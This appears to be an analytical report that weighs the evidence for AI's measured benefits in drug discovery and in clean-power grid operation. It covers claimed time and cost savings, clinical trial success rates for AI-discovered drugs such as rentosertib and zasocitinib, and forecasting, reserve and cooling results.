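Chemists design a few molecules, make them, test them, analyse the results and start again. Dey and Amour (2025), in *Applications of artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, call this the design-make-test-analyse cycle. AI can help chemists decide which molecules to make next, through a technique called active learning. The model predicts how well each possible molecule will perform and how uncertain that prediction is. It then recommends some molecules because they look promising and others because testing them would improve its predictions the most. The new results go back into the model before the next round.

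Active learning reduces the number of rounds and molecules needed, but it does little to speed up making and testing each molecule, which account for most of the work needed to get a candidate into human trials, according to William Blair's *How AI Is and Isn't Rewriting the Life of a Drug*. If a molecule's effect on cells in a dish poorly predicts its effect on patients, active learning will also efficiently find molecules that work in the dish but may not work in patients.

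### What companies and researchers have measured

Nearly all the figures on time saved come from companies describing their own projects. In the table, a "candidate" is a molecule that a company has chosen for the safety studies done before human trials.

| Project | With AI | Comparison given |
|---|---|---|
| Insilico, 22 candidates, 2021 to 2024 | 12 to 18 months, 60 to 200 molecules per project | 2.5 to 4 years |
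| Insilico, lung-scarring drug | about 18 months, $2.6 million | 4 to 6 years |
| Recursion, average across projects | 17 months, about 300 molecules | 42 months, 2,500 molecules |
| Recursion, cancer drug REC-617 | under 11 months, 136 molecules | none |

The first row comes from Insilico Medicine itself, the second from Santoro's (2026) essay for the University of Chicago's ProMarket, and the last from a Recursion press release.

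How much AI saves depends heavily on the comparison. Insilico's figures imply a 40% cut in time if a project takes 18 months instead of two and a half years, and a 75% cut if it takes 12 months instead of four years. Recursion's averages imply a 60% cut, but its chief executive, Najat Khan, did not say which steps the months covered. In Fierce Biotech's *After a decade of hype, Najat Khan is bringing Recursion back down*, she put the industry's usual number of molecules at 2,500 to almost 5,000, so that comparison is imprecise too.

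An average time to reach a candidate also leaves out projects that never produced one. Companies that pick their own targets may choose ones that suit their software, while the industry average includes harder cases. The companies' figures make it likely that AI shortens this part of the work, perhaps considerably, but they cannot show how long the same projects would have taken without it.

The investment bank TD Cowen surveyed 80 industry leaders and insiders and found that AI was cutting the cost and time of preclinical work by "as much as 70%", according to Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026). Such surveys do not settle how much AI helps, because this figure is an upper limit and comes from people describing their own industry.

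Hill and Stein's study is independent, though it covers only AlphaFold. They compared proteins with and without a laboratory structure at the time DeepMind released its predictions in 2021. The predictions added much more information about the proteins without one, so a difference in later research is probably due to AlphaFold. Basic research on those proteins rose by 15% to 40% relative to the others. But Hill and Stein found no matching rise in experiments that test whether possible drugs bind to them, an early step in drug discovery.

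The drug data are noisy, cover only about three years and omit work that companies keep private. An effect may also take longer to appear, since researchers need to learn what a protein does before they try to target it with a drug. Laboratories still solve protein structures at almost the same rate as before, often starting from AlphaFold's predictions. So far, there is clearer public evidence that AlphaFold has widened biological research than that it has produced new drug projects.

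### Where "30 to 70 percent" comes from

*Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, says that AlphaFold has made the early stages of finding a drug 30% to 70% cheaper. This is one of the more precise benefit claims in the debate, and the article uses it as part of its case against several bills in Congress. One of these, the AI LEAD Act, would make developers liable for harm from unreasonably dangerous systems. The article quotes an advocate who says such a law would have discouraged the experimentation that led to AlphaFold.

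The article's text does not name a study for the range, whose origin remains unclear. The closest match is in a review by Khairil and colleagues, which came out later and so cannot be the source. They write, also without a citation, that AI platforms may cut the time needed to find targets and first molecules by about 30% to 70%. This range covers the time saved by AI in general, whereas Reason's is about cost and only AlphaFold. For costs, the review reports industry estimates of 15% to 22%. EY's figure of a 44% saving on preclinical testing falls within Reason's range, but it is a forecast for generative AI at "peak adoption".

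A rough calculation also casts doubt on the claimed 30% saving. If AlphaFold saved a company the full $100,000 that a typical structure might cost, that would be about 4% of the $2.6 million Insilico reports spending on a candidate, and a smaller share of a more expensive project. Some structures cost far more, and AlphaFold may save money in other ways, such as by helping chemists choose better molecules. But a 30% saving on Insilico's project would be $780,000, and neither the article nor the review shows where it would come from. The figure is best treated as an unsupported estimate, not a measured effect of AlphaFold.

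### What a faster search does to the whole timeline

Suppose a drug takes twelve years to reach patients, and five of those years come before human trials. If AI halves those five years, the drug arrives after nine and a half years, which shortens the total time by about a fifth. A headline about "halving discovery time" can therefore be accurate even though the wait for patients falls by much less than half.

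By the same calculation, a 70% cut in the work before trials, TD Cowen's upper limit, would shorten the path by 29%. Recursion's 25 months would shorten it by 17%, if the company's comparison is right. Sertkaya and Berger give shorter estimates, with 31 months of non-clinical work in a total of just under ten years. On those figures, halving the early work would save only about an eighth of the total.

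Some policy claims go further. ITIF (2024), the think tank whose president opposed the superintelligence ban, said AI may cut the whole development time "by roughly half", from a usual 15 or 16 years. In the twelve-year example, AI could not do that even if it removed all five years before trials, because seven would remain. ITIF's estimate therefore depends on large savings in regulatory review and in trials, where patients still need time to respond to treatment. Demis Hassabis, who heads both Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, hopes only to cut discovery from years to months, as Bloomberg's *DeepMind CEO Sees AI Cutting Drug Discovery From Years to Months* (2025) reported. If the five years before trials became six months, the drug would still take seven and a half years.

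Beyond any time saved, a cheaper search lets a company try more drugs. Respondents to TD Cowen's survey expected the number of new programmes to grow by more than 10% within three to five years. The number of extra medicines this yields depends on how often the new candidates work in patients. Koller worries that, without a better understanding of disease, AI may mostly help companies fail faster.

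## Do drugs found with AI succeed in patients?

Drugs found with AI have a good record in phase I trials, but few have finished phase II. IntuitionLabs, a vendor of AI services, reports that a 2025 paper on Insilico's lung drug rentosertib cautioned that such drugs had so far failed in phase II about as often as others, and that none had yet got through phase III. The usually quoted success rates come from a 2024 study.

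As of 18 November 2026, the FDA had not approved any drug discovered or designed with AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that the agency is due to decide on in March 2027. There is no agreed standard for calling a drug AI-discovered, so any count of approvals depends on a judgement about which drugs qualify. Including new uses for old drugs would change the count. In early 2020 the company BenevolentAI used its software to suggest that baricitinib, an arthritis pill, might help people with Covid-19, and the FDA approved that use in 2022.

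### The 2024 study

Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, reported that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered molecules succeeded in phase I and about 40% in phase II. The study came from the Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. The researchers searched the pipelines of more than 100 "AI-native" biotech companies, which build their research around AI, and found 75 compounds that had entered human trials since 2015.

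Most of the 75 drugs were still in trials, so the percentages are based on far fewer. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, a review of AI in kidney medicine, reports that 21 of the 24 compounds with phase I results succeeded (87.5%), as did four of the ten with phase II results.

The study defined AI-discovered drugs broadly. It included small molecules, vaccines and biological drugs such as antibodies that AI had helped to find. It also included drugs aimed at a target that AI had picked, and old drugs for which AI had suggested a new use. A drug that works against an AI-chosen target is evidence that AI can find causes of disease, but chemists may have designed the molecule without AI. Old drugs have an advantage in phase I because people have already taken them, so including them probably raises the success rate somewhat.

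The paper's abstract does not define success. A drug might succeed by meeting its trial's goals or by moving on to the next phase. The historical averages in the Sertkaya and Berger study and the Norstella study are based on drugs that moved on. If Jayatunga and colleagues counted trials that met their goals, the comparison is biased in favor of AI, because companies sometimes abandon a drug that has proved safe.

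About half of the trials were for cancer, which may bias the comparison in the opposite direction, because cancer drugs fail more often than most. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an estimate that under 5% of cancer drugs get through all three phases. A set of conventional drugs with the same share of cancer treatments might therefore have done worse than the industry average.

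### What the rates would mean for approval

At Norstella's historical success rates, a drug entering phase I has a 6.7% chance of approval (0.47 × 0.28 × 0.55 × 0.92). Replacing the phase I rate with the 0.875 rate for AI drugs raises that chance to 12.4%. Also replacing the phase II rate with 0.40 raises it to 17.7%. The table also shows the same calculation with Sertkaya and Berger's rates.

| Rates used | Chance of approval, Norstella | Chance of approval, Sertkaya and Berger |
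|---|---|---|
| Historical rates throughout | 6.7% | 12.5% |
| AI rate in phase I only | 12.4% | 18.3% |
| AI rate in phase II only | 9.5% | 13.9% |
| AI rates in phases I and II | 17.7% | 20.3% |

PitchBook, which sells data to investors, similarly projects that the chance of success will rise from about 8% to 18% if the early results last, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. Both calculations assume that AI-discovered drugs will do as well as others in phase III and at the FDA, and there is almost no record to check that against.

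Ten drugs are also too few to give a reliable phase II success rate. Four of the ten succeeded, and the exact 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that would fit that result, runs from 12% to 74%. If 87.5% of drugs pass phase I and the later stages match Norstella's rates, the chance of approval could be anywhere from about 5%, below the historical average, to 33%.

If AI made no difference in phase II and the true success rate were Norstella's 28%, a group of ten drugs would still produce four or more successes about 30% of the time. Researchers would need results for more than a hundred drugs to have a good chance of telling a true rate of 40% from one of 28%.

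The phase I figure is firmer. Its confidence interval runs from 68% to 97%, and the lower end is above Norstella's average of 47% and Sertkaya and Berger's 60%, though below the FDA's rough figure of 70%. But the interval accounts only for chance, not for how the companies and drugs were chosen, and *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational methods for difficult cancer targets, warns that the sample was not random.

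Whether 40% is a good result in phase II also depends on the average it is compared with. Jayatunga and colleagues called it comparable to the industry's past record, while PitchBook compared it with an average of 29% and saw an improvement.

### Why phase I might look better than phase II

Phase I results depend mostly on how a molecule behaves in the body, including how long it lasts and what harm it does. Phase II results depend much more on whether the target matters in the disease. The pattern in the 2024 study therefore suggests, as *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* puts it, that AI is good at producing "well-behaved, drug-like molecules" but has not made it easier to know which targets to act on to help patients. This fits Koller's complaint about badly chosen targets.

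PitchBook suggested instead that the high phase I success rate might reflect better choice of targets. This is less convincing, because a poor target is usually discovered in phase II, when a safe drug fails to treat the disease.

*Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* presents an explanation from Bender and colleagues that gives AI less credit. They argue that most AI programmes work on well-understood diseases with familiar kinds of chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. If so, a conventional company that chose equally safe projects might have done equally well in phase I. A fair test would compare AI-discovered drugs with conventional drugs of the same type for the same targets, but the 2024 study compared them with the whole industry.

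Phase I results are decent evidence that AI-discovered drugs are at least as safe in early trials as other drugs, but weaker evidence that AI is the reason. Phase I trials are small and short, so they can miss harms that are rare or slow to appear.

### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is a good test of AI because Insilico used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs for no known reason. About five million people have the disease, and half of patients die within three to four years. Existing drugs can slow the disease but do not stop or reverse it.

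*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* describes Insilico's first safety test of rentosertib, in 78 healthy people. The company ran a second phase I trial in China, then a phase IIa trial, a small early version of phase II, with 71 patients at 22 Chinese sites. Researchers randomly assigned the patients to 12 weeks of a placebo or of rentosertib at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking what. Patients could stay on their usual medicines, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, a survey of new drugs for the disease.

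The trial mainly tested safety. Insilico Medicine reported that side effects occurred at similar rates in all four groups, that few were serious, and that they went away when patients stopped treatment. The side effects included liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium.

The trial attracted attention for a secondary result, the change in forced vital capacity, which is the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. Average capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres in the group taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. A rise would be striking in a disease that normally only gets worse. Insilico also found changes in blood proteins linked to scarring.

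However, each group had only about 18 patients, so one unusual reading could change a group's average considerably. Two patients, one of them on placebo, had measurements before treatment that differed by more than 600 millilitres, and Insilico ran an extra analysis without them. An error of that size in one patient would shift the average of an 18-person group by 33 millilitres, more than a quarter of the gap between the 60 mg group and the placebo group. Twelve weeks is also a short time in a disease that lasts years. The trial's lead investigator, Zuojun Xu of Peking Union Medical College, said that larger studies would need to confirm the findings.

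Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that it had treated the first patient in a larger, phase III trial. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the company plans to enrol about 320 patients at 47 centres in China and compare the drug with a placebo over a year. The trial registry gives October 2029 as the expected date for the main results.

Insilico called this the world's first phase III trial of a drug driven by generative AI, but Generate Biomedicines had treated the first patient in its own phase III programme in January. Its drug, GB-0895, is an antibody for severe asthma that patients would receive by injection every six months, and the company plans two trials of 786 people each. Generate says it "optimized" the antibody with AI to bind tightly and last longer in the body. Insilico's claim to be first therefore holds only if it excludes drugs that were improved with AI rather than invented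 with it.

### Zasocitinib

The evidence that zasocitinib works is much better. The drug blocks TYK2, an immune signalling protein, to treat plaque psoriasis, a disease in which the immune system causes thick, scaly patches of skin. The American company Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it, and the Japanese company Takeda now owns it.

Takeda tested the pill in two main phase III trials, with 693 and 1,108 people. After 16 weeks, 69% to 71% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. The benefit seems to last. Campbell (2026), in *EADV 2026*, reported from a European dermatology congress that up to 93% of the patients who had responded by week 24 kept their response until week 52 in the smaller trial and week 40 in the larger one. That figure covers only patients who had already responded, so it doesn't show what share of all patients stay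 clear.

In a third trial, Takeda compared its drug with Sotyktu, a Bristol Myers Squibb pill that blocks the same protein and is already on sale. The trial enrolled 606 adults with moderate to severe psoriasis and lasted 16 weeks. *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (Gardner, 2026) reported in June that Takeda's drug had beaten Sotyktu, and Takeda presented the detailed figures in September.

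| Result at week 16 | Zasocitinib, 30 mg a day | Sotyktu, 6 mg a day |
|---|---|---|
| Psoriasis score down by 100% | 36.5% | 13.9% |
| Psoriasis score down by at least 90% | 62.5% | 34.0% |
| Skin completely clear in the doctor's overall rating | 43.2% | 18.5% |

For every nine people treated with zasocitinib instead of Sotyktu, about two more would have completely clear skin. Takeda reported no new safety problems, and the most common side effects across its phase III psoriasis trials were colds, other nose and throat infections, and acne. Sixteen weeks is too short to compare the two drugs' long-term risks.

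In September 2026 the FDA accepted Takeda's application for priority review, a faster procedure. The FDA is due to decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). The European regulator is also reviewing the drug.

### Should zasocitinib count as AI-discovered?

If the FDA approves zasocitinib, many people will probably call it the first AI-discovered drug. According to AIAIAI.FYI, Peter Tummino, head of research and development at Nimbus, rejects the label "first AI-approved drug" for the molecule, which the company found in 2020.

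Nimbus assessed more than 13,000 compounds by combining machine learning with physics-based simulation. Zasocitinib counts as an AI drug if the term covers any drug designed largely by computer, but probably not if it covers only drugs that a trained model invented, since the physics is not learned from data. Researchers already knew about the drug's target, TYK2, so AI did not find that either.

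Zasocitinib and Sotyktu both block TYK2, a known target, so the difference between them comes mainly from the molecules and their doses, not from a better theory of the disease. Takeda says that in laboratory tests zasocitinib is more than a million times more selective for TYK2 than for closely related proteins. Careful computer-aided design may have produced a better drug here, but one pair of drugs can't show how often that happens.

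If zasocitinib counts as an AI-discovered drug, then AI has helped produce a drug that succeeded in three phase III trials. No other AI-discovered drug has yet been shown to work in a phase III trial. Anyone who cites zasocitinib should therefore say which software Nimbus used and for which step. The drug is reasonable evidence for the value of computer-aided chemistry, but we can infer little from it about chatbots or other general-purpose models.

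### Drugs that failed

Schrödinger, a company known for its physics-based design software, halted development of its leukaemia drug SGR-2921 in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths, according to IntuitionLabs. Anyone who counts zasocitinib as a success for AI should, by the same definition, count SGR-2921 as a failure. The deaths also show that good computational design does not rule out serious harm in patients, whatever the average success rate in phase I.

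DSP-1181, the molecule that Merck mentioned to Pennsylvania's legislators, failed less dramatically. Exscientia, a British AI company, and the Japanese drug company Sumitomo designed it to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* notes that its development ended after phase I even though it had looked safe. The review adds that companies drop drugs for many reasons, including weak effects, competition and changes of strategy. DSP-1181 could be a success in a count of trials that met their safety goals, but it would be a failure in a count of drugs that moved on to phase II.

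Several other programmes disappointed their developers:

- **REC-994.** Recursion reported that this drug had limited effect in patients, and then cut back its list of projects.
- **Exscientia's cancer programme.** The company stopped work on a drug that blocks the A2A receptor after a competitor's data suggested that the approach did not work well.
- **BenevolentAI's lead drug.** When it failed, the company cut its workforce by 30%.
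- **VRG50635.** Verge Genomics used AI to identify this candidate for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal nerve disease. It did not get past an early trial, as Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reported.

Khairil and colleagues describe the first three of these. Around nine in ten drugs that enter trials fail anyway, so such a list can't show that AI does worse than ordinary methods. But companies that find molecules with AI still have the usual failures, mostly because of the biology. Exscientia, for example, ended its programme because of a rival's results, which suggests that it doubted the target more than its own molecule.

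The evidence that AI-discovered drugs work in patients remains limited. Zasocitinib clearly works, but whether it counts as AI-discovered is disputed. Rentosertib's promising result comes from about 18 patients on the best dose. *Computer-aided drug discovery*, a review that lists many AI-assisted drugs now in trials, warns against treating such lists as evidence that AI improves the chance of success.

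### Whether patients get the drugs sooner

Rentosertib moved quickly through the early stages of a long development process. Insilico went from a target to a candidate molecule in about 18 months, and from the target to the first human trial in about 30 months. Khairil and colleagues put the usual time from target to phase I at three to six years. On that comparison, AI saved about six months to three and a half years.

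The trials have not been unusually quick. Insilico began phase I in 2022, according to *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Emerging Pharmaceutical Technologies*, so main results in October 2029 would come about seven years later, before regulatory review. Sertkaya and Berger's average is also about seven years, but it includes review. Some of Insilico's time passed between trials, as it published its phase IIa results in June 2025 but did not treat the first phase III patient until September 2026.

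Zasocitinib has moved faster. If the FDA approves it in March 2027, it will have taken about seven years to go from identification to market, including some of the work before human trials. But Takeda is a large company that could pay for several big trials, the drug's target was already known, and priority review shortened the wait for the FDA's decision. None of these advantages came from AI, so it is hard to say how much AI sped up the drug's development.

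Santoro argues that finding molecules was never the costly, failure-prone part of making a medicine. He is right about failure, since most drugs fail in people, but less clearly right about cost. In Sertkaya and Berger's fuller estimate, the work before human trials makes up 40% of a drug's cost, so a cheaper search could matter even if AI-discovered drugs succeed no more often than others.

Legislators who vote on AI bills in 2027 may know whether the FDA has approved zasocitinib, but they will not yet have the main phase III results for GB-0895 or rentosertib. Generate expects to finish enrolling patients in its asthma trials of GB-0895 in the first half of 2028, and the trial registry lists late 2028 or early 2029 as the estimated date for the main results.

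## What has AI done for the planning and running of clean power?

Evidence about AI should be easier to get in power systems than in medicine, because a grid operator finds out within a day whether a forecast was right, while a drug developer can wait years to learn whether a molecule works. That is true for forecasting, and researchers have also run real trials in cooling systems. Much of the other evidence comes from simulations, estimates of potential, and companies' descriptions of their own software.

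### Forecasting wind, sun and demand

A wind or solar forecast usually takes two steps. A weather model predicts wind, cloud and temperature across a region, and a second model uses those predictions to estimate the output of particular wind or solar farms. *Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasting with Tree-Based Machine Learning and Weather Ensembles* (2026) distinguishes two errors in the weather data. The weather forecast may be wrong for a point on the model's map, or right for that point but wrong for turbines some distance away.

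AI has long helped with the second step, and there is still room for improvement. In *Multi-site Learning for Forecasting Day-Ahead Wind-Power Production for Onshore Wind Farms*, Kean and O'Sullivan (2026) trained one neural network on records from 88 British wind-farm units, instead of a separate network for each. At nine each morning, the network forecasts power production for every hour of the next day. On a year of past data, its average error at 82 units was 18% smaller than that of the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs Britain's grid. In a harder test, the researchers left one unit at a time out of the training data, and the network's forecasts were more accurate than NESO's at 32 of the 40 units left out.

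This was a test on past data, not a live trial. Kean and O'Sullivan also removed hours when the grid seemed to be restricting a unit's output, although control rooms have to deal with those hours too. NESO removes such hours in roughly the same way when it scores its own forecasts.

For the first step, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run an AI weather model alongside its physics-based one since February 2025. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that the AI model did better on the vast majority of variables. Wind near the ground may be an exception. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) compared a newer version of the AI model with the physics-based one at more than 9,000 weather stations from July to November 2025. Each system made 50 forecasts at a time to show the range of likely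 outcomes. The physics-based forecasts of wind speed were substantially better at every lead time, but a routine statistical correction removed much of the difference. The stations measured wind ten metres above the ground, well below the hub of a modern turbine.

AI weather models are improving quickly. In a June workshop talk, *Using AI for Operational Forecast Production*, Rohwer (2026) said they still lacked some of the variables and detail that power forecasters need. In September, Google released a model that provides some of what was missing, with hourly forecasts of solar radiation on a grid of about 11 kilometres. In *WeatherNext 3*, Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) tested it for six weeks against ECMWF's AI system. It was about 10% better at forecasting conditions higher in the atmosphere and 5% better at forecasting wind speed at weather stations. These scores are for weather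 forecasts, and the gain in power forecasts could be larger or smaller.

Solar forecasts also improve demand forecasts. Grid operators can't directly measure the output of most rooftop panels, so on a sunny day it looks like a fall in demand. NESO found that a new solar forecast cut the error in its demand forecast by 8%. In Texas, the grid operator ERCOT uses machine learning to forecast the charge held in batteries and the demand of large, flexible users, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025).

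### From a better solar forecast to a smaller reserve

NESO's new solar forecast, Quartz Solar, is the best-documented case of AI in a control room. It comes from Open Climate Fix, a British non-profit, and combines satellite images of clouds with weather forecasts and recent solar output. It updates far more often than an ordinary weather forecast. Control room engineers consulted it daily for more than two years during its development.

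NESO's *Solar PV Nowcasting* (2026), the project's closing report, says the operator's 2021 forecast had an average error of 650 megawatts (MW) for up to two hours ahead. The first new model cut this to 233 MW and a later one to 190 MW. Open Climate Fix's *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m* (2025) accordingly calls the tool 2.8 times more accurate than previous forecasts. A later comparison in NESO's report shows a smaller improvement but is probably more useful. Errors were 38% to 39% below those of two forecasts already in use, and errors of a gigawatt occurred on 5% of days instead of 23%.

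Smaller solar forecast errors let an operator hold less reserve, but the reserve falls by a smaller percentage than the errors do, because it also covers errors in forecasting wind and demand, and unrelated errors partly cancel out. Suppose the typical solar error is 300 MW and all other errors together are typically 400 MW. The combined error is √(300² + 400²) = 500 MW. Halving the solar error reduces the total to √(150² + 400²) = 427 MW, a fall of only about 15%.

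NESO says the actual reduction in reserve is up to 96 MW in each half-hour, worth up to £30 million a year. Holding 96 MW less for all 8,760 hours of a year would save about 841,000 megawatt-hours of reserve, which implies a price of about £36 for each megawatt held for an hour.

The 96 MW figure appears to come from tests on past data. In *Dynamic Reserve Setting*, Kalair (2024) added the new solar forecasts to six models that recommend how much reserve to hold. Positive reserve can add power to the grid, and negative reserve can take it away. The models for positive reserve are designed to recommend too little in only 0.3% of cases.

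| Reserve model | Change in reserve | Cases with too little positive reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, six hours ahead | 85 MW less | 0.6% before, 0.8% after |
| Positive, 11 am the day before | 98 MW less | 1.1% before, 1.3% after |
| Positive, 8 am the day before | new forecasts not used | no change |
| Negative, six hours ahead | 35 MW more | not applicable |
| Negative, 11 am the day before | 9 MW more | not applicable |
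| Negative, 8 am the day before | 51 MW more | not applicable |

So part of the saving came from accepting more risk, as an increase of 0.2 percentage points means about 35 more half-hours a year with too little reserve. A smaller reserve also does not prove that the forecast is better. When Kalair removed all solar information from the six-hour model, its recommended reserve fell by 141 MW, and the share of cases with too little reserve rose to 0.9%.

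A fairer test holds the risk constant. With no national solar forecast, the 11 am model recommended 50 MW less than before and fell short in 1.3% of cases. With the new forecasts, it recommended 98 MW less than before and fell short equally often, so the forecasts accounted for about 48 MW of the reduction. At £36 per MW per hour, that would save £15 million a year, half of the advertised saving. This is a rough figure from one model, but it shows how much the estimated saving depends on the comparison.

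The improvement in reserve also came mainly from forecasts that gave a range of likely outcomes. Better single-number forecasts brought little benefit unless the model allowed more risk. This makes sense because reserve is held for days when the forecast is far off, and average error is a poor measure of those days.

Published statements differ on how firm the £30 million is. NESO wrote "up to" £30 million in its closing report, but its *How solar is providing secure, clean and affordable energy to Great Britain* gives "approximately" and Open Climate Fix gives "at least". The developer also claims a saving of 300,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. This is about what an efficient gas plant would emit in generating 841,000 megawatt-hours. The figure would be right if each megawatt of reserve meant a megawatt of gas power. But reserve is capacity a plant holds back, so the true saving could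 be quite different.

NESO separately estimates that better demand forecasts save over £40 million a year, using a rule of thumb that 10 MW is worth about £20 million. That is about £2 million per megawatt of forecast error, compared with about £0.3 million per megawatt of reserve in the reserve estimate. Neither estimate is based on a measured fall in NESO's bills.

Machine learning may save more when an operator uses it to set the whole reserve. NESO's *Dynamic Reserve Setting innovation project seeks to reduce balancing costs* reports early results in which such a tool calculated a reserve 300 MW lower on average than the older method did. Wind probably matters more here than sun, since Kalair found it among the most important inputs to the reserve models. Kean and O'Sullivan cite an estimate that replacing a megawatt of other generation with wind adds £6.58 an hour to Britain's reserve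 costs, while a perfectly predictable replacement would cut them by £2.44. Perfect wind forecasts would therefore save about £9 per megawatt each hour, and an 18% smaller forecast error would save only part of that.

### Studying requests to connect

AI might speed up both the paperwork and the engineering in the interconnection queue. In April 2025, PJM (2025) announced that it would work on both with Google and Tapestry, a grid project of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

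The first product, HyperQ, reads developers' applications and flags errors. For example, it checks that a developer controls the land and has signed in ink where the rules require it. An application can run to 6,000 pages. Latitude Media's *Tapestry is using AI to help PJM clear its interconnection backlog*, an article sponsored by Google, reports that HyperQ reads an application in minutes, while such checks take weeks by hand.

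PJM has used HyperQ since the first round of its new procedure, which attracted 811 applications by April 2026. PJM (2026) then expected the tool to shorten its studies and planned to evaluate the effect, but had not yet measured it. The time saved is probably limited, because reading applications is only the first step in a procedure that should take one to two years. The tool also does not favour clean power. Gas made up 48% of the capacity in the round and storage 30%, while wind, solar and solar-storage projects made up 13%.

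Faster engineering studies could save more time. Engineers simulate the grid with a group of proposed plants connected, remove one line or generator at a time, and look for overloads. If a developer drops out, the engineers may have to start again. pv magazine USA's *Grid operator PJM enters collaboration to streamline interconnection applications* (2025) quotes a federal energy commissioner, David Rosner, on a test at MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest. Software called SUGAR took ten days to reproduce a study that had taken nearly two years by hand, with "largely similar results".

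This is the most impressive figure for interconnection, but Rosner called the software an "automation solution", and AI may have nothing to do with its speed. The rerun could also use data that engineers had already collected and decisions they had already made, while for a new study they would have to do that work first.

Slides by Page Crahan, Tapestry's general manager, advertise planning simulations that run 30 times faster (Crahan). Planners in Chile use the company's tool to model the grid hour by hour for 20 years ahead, which would be slow with older software. The slides also promise a boost of $20.9 billion a year to the economy, a figure from a Deloitte study that Google and Tapestry commissioned. This is the estimated value of building energy infrastructure faster, so we can learn little from it about how much of the speedup would come from AI.

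Other organisations are trying AI in this field. Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster* reports that the utility Duke Energy has had success with parts of the process, and Walton (2026), in *Machine Learning Curves*, describes joint work by ERCOT and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

### Raising the limit on existing lines

A power line can carry only so much current before it gets too hot, expands and sags towards the ground. How hot it gets depends on the weather. When its temperature is steady, the heat going in equals the heat going out:

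I²R + S = C + E

At a wire's highest safe temperature, the largest safe current is I = √((C + E − S)/R), where R is the wire's resistance, S is the heat from sunshine, C is the heat that moving air carries away and E is the heat that the wire radiates.

Utilities have traditionally set a fixed limit on a power line's current for a whole season, assuming hot weather and little wind. Dynamic line rating uses present or forecast weather instead. If a breeze doubles the line's net cooling (the heat it loses to the air and by radiation, minus the heat it gains from the sun), the line can safely carry about 41% more current, because heating rises with the square of the current. The method suits wind power, since the wind that turns the turbines often cools nearby lines too.

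The equation is ordinary physics and needs no AI, but machine learning can help estimate the wind along a line that has only a few sensors, and forecast the limit so that an operator can plan the next day around it. IEA's *AI for energy optimisation and innovation* estimates that AI could unlock up to 175 GW of extra capacity on existing lines. An article by IEA staff in RiEnergia attributes the same 175 GW to remote sensors as well as AI. The figure is a technical potential, not a gain that operators have recorded. Not every line can gain capacity this way, because equipment at either end or voltage stability sometimes sets a lower limit than heat does.

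### Choosing which plants run

Operators schedule power plants by looking for the cheapest plan that meets demand without overloading a line, even if a piece of equipment fails. Starting a plant is a yes-or-no decision, so 100 plants allow 2^100 combinations, about a million trillion trillion, for a single hour. The full equations for alternating current make the problem harder, and operators commonly use simplified ones.

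A model trained on past solutions can predict most of the answer to a new problem. In *Learning to Solve Large-Scale Security-Constrained Unit Commitment Problems*, Xavier, Qiu and Ahmed (2021) used such predictions to speed up a conventional solver. On large, realistic test grids, the solver ran 4.3 times faster on average than it did without the predictions, and it could still guarantee how close its answer was to the cheapest. Without that guarantee, it ran 10.2 times faster, with no visible loss of quality.

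These are simulations. A model that replaces the solver can be even faster, but it may propose a schedule that overloads a line, so an operator would still need to check its answer with the proper equations. Speed alone saves no fuel, but it helps if the operator uses the extra time to find a cheaper schedule or prepare for more kinds of weather.

### Cooling buildings and data centres

The chillers, pumps and fans in a large cooling system usually follow fixed rules written by engineers. A trained controller instead predicts how each change in settings will affect temperature and energy use, then picks the settings that use the least energy while keeping temperatures within safe limits.

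Google DeepMind's work in Google's data centres is the famous example. In 2016 the company announced that its model had cut the energy used for cooling by 40%. This was equivalent to a 15% cut in overhead, the company said, meaning the energy a data centre uses for anything other than computing. Overhead at Google's efficient sites was then roughly 12% on top of the energy used for computing, so the saving would be about 1.6% of a site's electricity. At first the model only advised human operators. By 2018 it was controlling the cooling directly, and Google reported average savings of around 30% on cooling energy.

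Those figures are the company's own statements about its buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022), also from DeepMind and Google, describes a later field trial in more detail. The trial, run with the building controls maker Trane, cut energy use by about 9% and 13% at two commercial facilities. This is close to the IEA's estimate that better control of heating, ventilation and air conditioning saves around 10% in buildings with management systems. Savings of this size are a better guide for an ordinary office than the 40% from 2016, though a badly run building could save more.

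### Where language models come in

Nearly all of these uses rely on specialised models. Quartz Solar, which NESO and Open Climate Fix developed between 2021 and 2025, combines a neural network for images and numbers with a model built from decision trees. The 2026 wind forecasts, the ECMWF and Google weather models, and the cooling controllers of 2016 to 2022 are also specialised, and none of these systems needs to read or write text.

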